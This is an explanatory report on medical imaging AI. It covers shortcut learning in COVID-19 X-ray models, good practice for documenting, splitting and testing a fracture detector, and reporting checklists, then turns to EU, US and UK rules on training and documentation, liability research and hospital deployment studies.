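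To find the cause, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker style common in positive images raised the networks' estimated odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised their estimates, because patients' positions differed between the two collections.

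Sixteen of the 61 papers used a pneumonia collection as the comparison group, commonly without mentioning that its patients were children aged one to five. This made the shortcut even easier, because a network could do well by telling adults from children. People also combine public collections and republish them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". One team tested its model on a collection it thought was new, but which contained both of the datasets used for training.

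A student can look for shortcuts by hiding the part of the image that shows the disease. In one experiment that Roberts and colleagues cite, researchers removed the lungs from chest X-rays. A model could still identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly, and it "diagnosed" COVID-19 with an area under the curve of 0.68, where 0.5 is guesswork. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free program that checks a collection before training and suggests which images to inspect by hand. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, and found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

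Drawing all the images from one region does not guarantee that a network will perform well on outside data. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish images instead, performance on such data again fell sharply.

### The question and the images

Before training an imaging algorithm, a research student should start its record with a dated statement of the question and the intended use. For an algorithm that finds wrist fractures on X-rays, the statement could be "mark possible fractures in adults with a new wrist injury, for emergency doctors who must decide on treatment before the radiologist's report arrives". "Detect wrist fractures" would be too vague. The longer version lets a clinician check whether doctors really face this decision and whether the algorithm's answer would arrive in time to affect it.

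The student should next record where the images came from, including the hospital, the dates, the scanners, and whether the patients were consecutive or selected. For a public dataset, the student should also record the original source of each group of images and the date or version of the download. Each exclusion should have a reason and a count. Of 3,400 adults with wrist X-rays, the student might exclude 250 already in a cast, 90 with metal implants and 60 without a side view, leaving 3,000. Excluding casts prevents the algorithm from using them as a shortcut, since a cast usually means that somebody has already found a fracture. Recording this exclusion also lets a clinician see that nobody has tested the algorithm on follow-up X-rays of patients in casts.

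Counting the images with and without the condition from each hospital and scanner would have exposed many of the COVID-19 problems. In a set of wrist images, if one scanner supplied 70% of the fractures but only 20% of the normal images, a clinician should suspect that the network has learned to recognise the scanner.

### Labels, and how far readers agree

The main guide to the rest of the record is CLAIM, an agreed list of items that a research paper on AI in medical imaging should report. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) ask researchers to say "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", because an expert's label may be uncertain. The student should define what counts as a fracture, and state who labelled the images, their experience, their instructions and what information they had besides the images. A radiologist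 who has read the emergency doctor's notes may label a faint line differently from one who has only the X-ray.

At least two people should label some of the same images independently, so that the student can measure how often they agree. Percentage agreement looks better than it is, because two readers who both call most wrists normal will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

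Suppose two radiologists label 500 wrist X-rays. They agree on 100 fractures and 340 normal wrists, and each calls a fracture on 30 images that the other calls normal. They therefore agree on 440 images, or 88%. Each calls a fracture 26% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.26² + 0.74², or about 62%. This gives a kappa of about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

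If experts disagree on 12% of images, a clinician should ask what an algorithm's reported accuracy of 97% means, because the student may have dropped the disputed images and kept only the easy ones. It is better to keep the disputed images and record how a third reader or a later CT scan settled each case.

### What to learn from clinicians

Koh and colleagues point out that teams develop many imaging tools in isolation, and that these tools may then struggle to reach routine use. The syllabus from the American societies gives clinical collaborators a formal role in development, but a student may have to seek them out.

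Clinicians can explain what a label means. Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, not to label training data, so "no new fracture" may describe a wrist with an old one. In COVID-19 research, a negative laboratory test did not prove that a patient did not have the disease, and most papers omitted the time between the test and the scan. Readers can also outline the same tumour very differently, so a student who trains a network on one person's outlines should find out how another expert would draw them.

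Radiographers also know how an image was taken. They often X-ray very sick patients from the front because these patients cannot stand for the standard view, in which the beam enters from behind. A network may then treat the view as a sign of severe disease. Any radiographer could quickly explain this to a student, who could easily miss it when working only from image files.

Workflow matters just as much, and the student could spend a few hours in the emergency department to learn who looks at wrist X-rays first, on what screen, and what happens next. If doctors already treat every patient with a tender scaphoid as having a possible fracture, even when the X-ray looks normal, then a negative result from the algorithm may not change those patients' care. The student should record each answer with a name and date, because it may change the research question, the labels or the exclusions.

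### Splitting by patient

The student now has to set some images aside for testing. Suppose each of the 3,000 patients has four views of the same wrist, 12,000 images in all, and the student randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing.

Take any test image. Each of its three siblings has a 20% chance of also landing in the test set, so the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one is in the training set is therefore

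1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

About 2,380 of the 2,400 test images would have another image from the same patient in the training set. The network could recognise the shape of a wrist from training and repeat the label it learned, so the score would partly measure memorisation. This is data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the network during training. The problem is worse with CT if the student treats each slice as a separate image, because one patient may contribute hundreds of slices.

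Splitting by patient removes this overlap. The student randomly assigns 2,400 patients to training and 600 to testing, keeping each patient's four images together. The record should state that the split was by patient and include a coded list of the patients in each set. A clinician can then check that the two sets add up to 3,000 patients and that nobody appears twice. The student must also check that no patient has two identity numbers, which can happen when datasets are merged.

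### Training settings and the threshold

The student should record the training settings so that another developer can repeat the work, even though most of them mean little to a clinician. These settings include the network's design, its starting weights, the learning rate (how much the weights change at each step), the rule for stopping training, and any random changes to the images, such as rotation. The student should also record how many versions they trained and how they chose the final one, since the best of 50 versions may have scored highest partly by luck.

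Clinicians can check the image preparation. Many COVID-19 teams shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on everyday photographs. At that size, each pixel in a wrist image covering 20 cm would span about 0.9 mm, and a hairline fracture could disappear before the network received the image. A radiologist can look at a few of the shrunken images and judge whether such fine detail is still visible.

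The threshold needs its own entry. Among the COVID-19 papers that calculated sensitivity and specificity on a separate test set, only one stated its threshold. The student should choose the threshold on a tuning set, a part of the training data kept back for adjusting the model, and fix it before opening the test set. (Researchers often call this a "validation" set, but Tejani and colleagues discourage the word because doctors may take it to mean proof that the model works.) A clinician should help decide which errors matter more. If missed fractures are the main concern, the student might pick a threshold of 0.35 because it gives 95% sensitivity on the tuning set. If sensitivity then falls to 90% on the test set, the record should give both figures so that clinicians can see the drop.

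### Testing elsewhere and studying the errors

The student needs X-rays from a second hospital for external validation, which Tejani and colleagues prefer to call external testing. The record should compare the two hospitals' patients, scanners, labelling methods and fracture rates, so that a clinician at a third hospital can judge which of the two is more like their own. Of the 37 neural-network papers that passed the COVID-19 screen, 29 reported no external validation.

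A network can perform well on external images and still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could infer a patient's sex from chest X-rays taken at new hospitals as well as at those that supplied the training data. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both groups of hospitals, a network could use sex to predict the disease and appear to work in both. The student should therefore hide the bones in the external images too and repeat the test.

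The student should report counts with the subgroup results and in the failure analysis, in which the student and a radiologist review every error together. Suppose 150 of the 600 test patients have a fracture and the algorithm misses 15. Seven of the missed fractures are scaphoid fractures, out of only 20 in the test set.

| Fracture | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scaphoid | 13 of 20 | 65% |
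| Other | 122 of 130 | 94% |
| All | 135 of 150 | 90% |

With 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for scaphoid fractures is wide, from about 43% to 82%, but a doctor would still have good reason to examine the scaphoid carefully when the algorithm marks nothing. The student should label this finding exploratory because they noticed it after seeing the results. A new set of scaphoid fractures could confirm it.

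### Code and versions

Finally, the student should save the code with an identifier for the exact version used, the trained weights, the random seed (the number that lets a computer repeat the same "random" choices) and a list of all software library versions. If privacy rules prevent sharing the images, the student can still publish the code. Only 13 of the 61 COVID-19 papers came with public code. Even a clinician who never opens these files can check that the version in the paper matches the one someone proposes to try on patients.

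### Which checklist fits which study

CLAIM suits most of the wrist project, but other checklists fit particular stages better. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that estimate the probability of a present or future condition, and replaces a 2015 version that researchers should no longer use. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an older checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small studies in which the algorithm first influences real care. It covers safety and how people use the system, as well as accuracy.

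| What the student's paper describes | Checklist | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Building the network and testing it on stored X-rays | CLAIM, 2024 Update | 44 |
| Predicting which patients will later need surgery | TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | 27 |
| Comparing the finished algorithm's answers with CT results | STARD-AI, 2025 | 40 |
| Letting a few emergency doctors use it with patients | DECIDE-AI, 2022 | 27 |

Some papers need more than one reporting guideline. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) assessed 16 guidance documents specific to imaging and found that none covered everything from development to monitoring after introduction. It recommended only four documents without changes, including the CLAIM update.

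### How well published papers comply

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak et al., 2025) pooled earlier reviews that had scored papers against CLAIM's original 42 items. Across 421 studies, the median paper reported 68% of the items that applied to it. The failure analysis, the reason for the sample size, the handling of missing data, and the patients' characteristics in each part of the dataset were each missing from at least half of the papers to which they applied.

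The evidence is mixed on whether reporting is improving. Koçak and colleagues found higher compliance after CLAIM appeared in 2020 than before, but no upward trend since. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, a review of 325 studies, found rising scores, although the average study earned only about half of the available points for its methods section. AuntMinnieEurope's *Charles Kahn on AI Advances in Radiology Publishing* (2026) reports that the field's rigour and reproducibility have improved significantly.

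The scores are somewhat subjective, because two people can disagree about whether a sentence on missing data is detailed enough to count. Of the 28 reviews with several scorers, only three measured how consistent the scorers were.

### Does a checklist improve the study or only its description?

A researcher can satisfy some CLAIM items without doing the work they describe. The item on external testing, for example, can be met by stating that none was done and justifying the omission. High compliance therefore does not guarantee a high-quality study. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI for detecting disease around dental implants, found that studies complied with 73% of CLAIM items on average, yet none included external validation.

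The COVID-19 review provides stronger evidence. All 61 papers in the detailed review had passed a documentation screen, but 54 of them had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Good documentation did not prevent the flaws, but it allowed the reviewers to find them.

Well-reported studies tend to be sounder. *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection* found that studies with a low risk of bias reported 84% of the items on a related checklist, MI-CLAIM, compared with 63% for the others. But none of the researchers said they had followed MI-CLAIM, so the checklist probably did not cause the difference. Careful researchers may both run sounder studies and report them more fully.

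Reviewers therefore need a separate tool to judge bias. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* discusses QUADAS-3, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and QUADAS-C, for comparisons such as reading with and without AI. QUADAS-C includes questions about whether the researchers allocated the tests fairly and whether people interpreting one test knew the result of the other.

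A checklist is more likely to improve a study if the student reads it before collecting any data. The student can then respond to an item on reader agreement by booking a second radiologist, and to an item on sample size by finding more scaphoid fractures. A student who first reads the checklist just before submission can only report shortcomings in either as limitations. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study that analysed sound, the lines for sample size and for error and fairness analysis are blank.

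## What training and documentation does the law require?

A journal may require a research student to complete a reporting checklist, but no law does. Legal requirements begin when a company sells the finished algorithm and a hospital uses it on patients. Manufacturers in the EU, the US and the UK must supply documents with a medical device. Rules on training hospital staff are much less extensive, and the most general one, in the EU's AI Act, became weaker in July 2026.

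### The EU's literacy duty

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides duties between the provider, which places an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a fracture detector, the provider is normally the maker and the deployer is the hospital. Article 4 has applied to both since 2 February 2025 and concerns AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use an AI system with awareness of its limits and risks.

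The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems for them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) replaced that wording from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Both versions require them to consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used, and on whom.

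Under the old text, an inspector could ask whether a hospital's radiologists knew enough, but the new text lets the inspector ask only what the hospital did to help them learn. Suppose a hospital runs a session on its fracture detector and a third of the radiologists still can't say which patients the tool excludes. If the hospital does nothing more, it probably complies with the new article, though it might have breached the old one.

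The European Parliament and Council explain that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. That reasoning concerns businesses in general and fits radiology departments less well. Still, the old duty was hard to apply, because neither version sets a syllabus, a number of hours or a test, and research has not established how much training readers need to use AI safely. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. The Act's main list of fines does not include Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law.

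### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 will add

The Act's more demanding rules apply to high-risk systems. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), an AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and a notified body (an independent organisation) must assess it. High-risk tools therefore include every AI device in class IIa or above. EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis in those classes, so the rules will cover detection and triage tools.

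The high-risk duties will not cover a device that a hospital makes for its own use under the device law's in-house exemption. If the research student's hospital adopted the wrist algorithm that way, it would be exempt from those duties but would still have to support its staff's AI literacy.

Article 13 will require a fracture detector to come with instructions that state its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger patients. The instructions must also help users interpret its output. But the maker has to give results for particular patient groups and information about the training data only "when appropriate". For example, the maker of a cancer detector tested on only 40 cancers in women under 50 could argue that a separate figure for that group would be too uncertain to include.

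Article 14 requires the maker to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, spotting malfunctions and overriding its output. It specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not help much. The radiographers in the experiment by Rainey and colleagues trusted their tool less after using it, but still could not tell which of its outputs to reject.

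Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", who must also be given support. If the hospital has reason to think the tool is putting patients at risk, it must suspend use and alert the maker and the authorities. The oversight requirement is the closest EU law comes to making training a prerequisite, but the article doesn't define competence or specify whether every radiologist who uses the tool is an overseer or only the person in charge of it.

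None of these three articles applies to medical devices yet. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that the 2026 amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Many tools will be exempt for longer, because a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the 2028 date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy a fracture detector in 2031 that has never had to meet Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, though it is unclear which public hospitals count as authorities.

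Until then, a maker's duties come mainly from the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires instructions that cover the intended purpose, performance, risks and any special training users need.

### A reform that could take devices out of the rules

Imaging tools may never come under Articles 13, 14 and 26. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the Medical Devices Regulation and its counterpart for laboratory tests. According to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), an official evaluation had attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the current rules.

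One part of the proposal would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's ordinary duties do not apply to high-risk products listed there. According to *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, the high-risk requirements would return only if the Commission reintroduced them through its own acts, and it had proposed none at the time of writing. On a literal reading, even the literacy duty in Article 4 would no longer apply to these tools, because Article 4 is not among the few provisions that still cover Section B products.

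The industry association MedTech Europe wants a single route to market. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements, and that a second set of obligations adds complexity and could delay patients' access to new technology. The association lost this argument in May 2026, when negotiators on the AI Act amendment kept devices under the high-risk rules, and it then turned to the reform of device law. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supports keeping human oversight and transparency requirements, but wants the notified bodies that already assess devices to check compliance under device law.

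Organisations representing doctors, hospitals, pharmacists and consumers replied in a joint letter, CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026). They point out that the AI Act already lets a maker prepare one set of technical documents and one declaration of conformity to cover both the Act and device law. They also warn that deployers' duties have no basis in device law, so these would disappear rather than move there.

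The complaint about duplication is reasonable for Article 13, since device law already requires instructions for use. It is much weaker for Article 26, which has no equivalent in device law. The 2026 amendment also provides a narrower remedy: by 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law gives equal protection, so that makers need not meet the same requirement twice. This power covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so it could remove the overlap while keeping the hospital's duty to appoint trained overseers.

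The European Parliament's health committee approved the reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the committee largely retained the Commission's proposal. The same day, the German testing association TÜV-Verband, some of whose members earn money from independent checks, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text before the reform becomes law. Hospitals therefore can't be sure whether to prepare for Article 26 in 2028, but they would need someone to monitor the tool anyway.

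### Labels and transparency in the United States

US law puts most of the burden on the tools' makers. Congress has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images, so the FDA still has authority over imaging tools.

The most specific binding rules, which receive little attention, are the conditions the FDA can attach when it creates a category for a new type of device. For software that detects and diagnoses disease on images, these include a label that describes the intended patients, the compatible scanners, the reading protocol and the tool's limitations. The maker must also describe the training users need and summarise its performance tests, with results broken down by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment. The category for triage software has similar conditions. These rules govern what the maker tells its customers,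 so the instructions for use can be more detailed than the public summary.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices of all kinds. It recommends that labels explain what the AI does, what data the developers used, how well the tool performs in relevant subgroups and how users should monitor it. It suggests a model card as one way to present this information. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in its final form, but it indicates what FDA reviewers are likely to ask for.

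A separate federal rule applies to developers of certified health IT, mainly electronic health record systems. Since January 2025 they have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply as part of a certified product, including the tool's intended use, its training data, and measures of its validity and fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden on developers. Removing it would make little difference to radiology, because hospitals usually buy imaging tools from other companies and run them through the image archive, which the rule does not normally cover.

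Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by healthcare providers that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to the tools they use to support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

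| US rule | Who has to act | Does it cover imaging tools? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA labelling conditions | Makers | Yes, for the device types they name |
| FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | Makers, voluntarily | Yes |
| Source attributes | Developers of certified health IT | Only tools they supply as part of a certified product |
| Non-discrimination duty | Providers with federal funding | Yes, but the duty to search depends on the tool's inputs |

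The focus on inputs is a poor fit for imaging. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can infer a patient's sex from a chest X-ray alone. Because the X-ray may be a network's only input, a hospital that checked only the list of inputs could conclude that the network uses no protected trait and miss the problem. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

No federal rule requires a hospital to train radiologists before they use AI. Federal law does require radiologists to complete eight hours of training in a new type of mammography, such as three-dimensional scans, before they interpret its images independently. Adding an AI tool that marks suspected cancers on those same images does not trigger this requirement.

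### Safety cases in the UK

The EU's AI Act does not bind hospitals in Great Britain, although makers that sell in both markets may well supply the same instructions. In England, two national clinical safety standards set many of the requirements. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it.

Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Under DCB0160, the hospital's officer oversees a hazard log, which lists how the software could contribute to harm, how likely and how serious each harm is, and what the hospital will do about it. For the fracture detector, one entry might be "tool leaves a scaphoid fracture unmarked and the doctor discharges the patient". The hospital might respond with staff training, an on-screen warning and a later check by a radiologist. It then rates the remaining risk and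 writes a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

The standards don't prescribe an AI course, but a hospital that lists training as a reason for rating a hazard as acceptable needs evidence that the training took place and, ideally, that it worked. Since there is hardly any evidence that such training works, a cautious safety officer would not rely on it alone. As another safeguard, the radiologist's later check would catch some missed scaphoid fractures even if the emergency doctor forgot the training.

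UK radiation law also requires anyone who carries out part of a medical exposure, including evaluating the image, to have adequate training, and the hospital must keep a record of it. The required subjects centre on radiation protection and imaging technique, so someone who reads scans can satisfy this law without learning anything about AI. However, an entitled, trained person must take responsibility for the evaluation.

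Professional rules fill some of the gap. Radiographers are expected to be competent in AI, and the General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with it. Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists is not legally binding, but a court or regulator may consult it when judging whether someone acted reasonably.

### Who answers for an error?

If the fracture detector and the radiologist both miss a broken scaphoid and the patient loses movement in the wrist, the patient could have a claim against any of three parties.

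A claim against the radiologist is usually for negligence, and depends on whether a reasonably competent radiologist would have made the same mistake. Agreeing with the tool is not in itself a defence. The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, as an NHS trust is in England. It may also be at fault itself if it used a tool meant for adults on children or ignored reports that the tool had stopped working.

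The maker may be liable for a defective product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

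In the United States, documentation can shift responsibility towards the doctor. Most states accept a doctrine under which the maker of a prescription device generally fulfils its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. If the maker states in the manual that the tool often misses scaphoid fractures, it has a defence even if the installer filed the manual and the radiologist never saw it. Wald noted that installers often file the manual.

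### How jurors respond to AI evidence

Courts have decided very few cases about imaging AI, so experiments are the best indication of how American jurors might react. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 adults a description of a lawsuit. In one version, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Participants were told different things about the AI, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

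| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | about 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The same, and the AI is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | about 73% |
| The same, and half of the AI's flags are false | about 49% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had flagged the missed bleed. If the AI had missed it too, that did not clearly protect the radiologist unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed a bleed. The radiologists who told Kim and colleagues that they would follow up a doubtful flag for legal reasons may therefore have judged their risk correctly. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed the disadvantage of having disagreed with it. In a second version, about a missed lung cancer, participants again judged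 the radiologist more harshly if the AI had flagged the cancer, but disclosing error rates made less difference.

This gives hospitals a legal reason to calculate a tool's error rates for their own patients. In Aidoc's published test, 94% of flags were correct, but at a hospital where bleeds are less common, only about half might be. A jury that heard only the 94% figure might think the radiologist had dismissed a warning that was almost certainly correct.

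The order of reading may also matter to jurors. In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with just over half when the radiologist had read it both before and after. A department might therefore gain some legal protection by recording the radiologist's first opinion before showing the AI's marks.

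In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. Accepting advice to give the standard treatment made the doctor seem more reasonable, but rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment had no similar effect.

Participants in these experiments read short summaries and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, any of which could weaken or strengthen the effect of an error rate. The results also have little bearing on England, where a judge normally decides a medical negligence claim without a jury.

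## What have hospitals learned from putting these tools into use?

Hospitals began installing AI imaging tools before lawmakers had settled these rules. Researchers have studied the process in one Swedish department, in a national programme in England and in a large breast-screening trial. Their findings allow a rough test of how much training and documentation matter compared with everything else a department must get right.

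### One department in Sweden

For *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people from a hospital radiology department with 40 employees: seven radiologists, four radiographers and a physician assistant. The department used a commercial tool that marks suspected abnormalities, including blood clots in the lungs that nobody had been looking for.

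Most of the difficulties staff described concerned money and IT. One radiographer said that licences and hardware cost "millions", and a radiologist said it could take a year to get a final answer from an IT department. Once the tool was running, it quite often froze, lagged or logged people out. Each scan went to a local server that removed the patient's identifying details, then to the cloud and back, so a fault at any step could delay the result.

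Staff wanted training on what the tool was for, when to use it and which buttons to press. The seller provided some of this through support hours included in the purchase. A radiologist who used the tool daily answered colleagues' questions and passed their requests to the company. People also taught themselves. One radiologist read scans in parallel with the tool and trusted it more when the two agreed. This is risky because both could miss the same clot, and the radiologist would then trust the tool more after an error.

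The tool also changed the department's routines. Someone had to take responsibility for following up unexpected findings, and patients now stay a little longer after a scan so they can hear about a finding before they go home.

The staff spoke well of the tool, and one radiographer said it very rarely flagged a false finding. But Nilsen and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they acknowledge that their volunteers may have been unusually enthusiastic. The interviews are better evidence of what took effort than of whether the tool or the training worked.

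### Why the NHS roll-out ran late

In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, which chose the tools. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. They followed three networks closely:

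| | Contracts signed | Tools in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September–December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July–December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

The programme ran late, but 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reports that 64 trusts now use AI, and that it supports one in three chest X-rays in England.

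Contracting accounted for the first four to ten months of delay. Each network received four to nine bids and then had to deal with queries from rejected suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts.

IT work and paperwork then delayed the rollout. Trusts stored and tracked their images on different systems, so engineers often had to connect the same tool separately at each trust. Many trusts accepted safety and data-protection forms only in their own format, and some of the committees that approved these forms seldom met. At trusts without a dedicated project manager, clinical staff did much of this work on top of their usual jobs.

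A lack of AI knowledge played a smaller part. Some members of the selection panels did not feel able to tell the competing products apart. Suppliers sent so much material, some of it highly technical, that panel members could easily have missed important details. The diagrams showing how a tool would connect to hospital systems often ignored the local set-up. Better-trained buyers and a short standard summary might have made the choice quicker, but they would not have made incompatible systems work together or stopped a rejected supplier from going to court.

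Training mostly took place just before a tool went live, so it does not explain why contracts were signed late. Eight networks planned to train "super users" who would then teach their colleagues. In the sessions the researchers observed, the supplier's staff demonstrated the tool on the hospital's own system and told readers to finish their assessment before looking at the AI's. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that some staff still lacked confidence afterwards and had wanted hands-on practice with cases. The sessions also did not resolve senior clinicians' main worry, which was who would be accountable if the AI missed a disease.

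One trust wanted only trained staff to use the tool but could not set access to its imaging system for each person, so it decided to keep a formal log of who had completed the training. Staff recognised that a log would be much harder to rely on in an emergency department, where far more people use the system and the team changes constantly.

Starting late does not necessarily harm patients. The researchers finished collecting data before most trusts had begun using AI, so they could not compare trained and untrained readers at work. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the protocol for a second phase, covers staff and patient experience, impact and costs, but no results seem to have been published yet.

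### Failures of data, infrastructure and people

Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, collected published examples of AI failures. They count a tool as failing if it performs worse than radiologists or adds costs or delays. They trace failures to the AI model, the technical infrastructure or human factors, and classify most data problems as model failures.

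| Cause | Examples in the review | In Sweden and England | Would training or documents help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model | Unusual anatomy, changes after surgery, blurred images, a changing patient population | Neither study measured accuracy | Documents can warn of known weaknesses, but only testing can find new ones |
| Infrastructure | Systems that cannot exchange data, too little computing power | Freezing and logouts; separate connection work at each trust | Very little |
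| People | Too much or too little trust in the tool, resistance to change, poor fit with the workflow | Staff unsure after training; unclear responsibility for follow-up | Often, though some problems need a manager's decision |

These causes overlap. If a tired expert mislabels training images, a human error becomes a data fault. Stogiannos and colleagues also describe image archives that accept the AI's result but don't let the radiologist correct it. A doctor on the ward may then see a false finding in the archive and act on it. Letting the radiologist correct the result before anyone else sees it would be more dependable than trying to teach every doctor how to interpret the AI's output.

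The review cannot show which cause is most common, because it covers a selection of published cases, and hospitals and companies have little incentive to publish their failures. Stogiannos and colleagues found particularly little research on infrastructure, which the Swedish and English staff had so much trouble with.

### A screening trial with experienced readers

MASAI, a randomised trial in southwestern Sweden, is the strongest evidence that a hospital can use an AI imaging tool safely. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. The detection rates below come from a position paper, *European Cancer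 Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening, and some are cancers that the readers missed. The rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met their criterion. The result does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

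In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI tool scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but looked at the image without the tool's marks before turning them on. They were told to recall women whose mammograms were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

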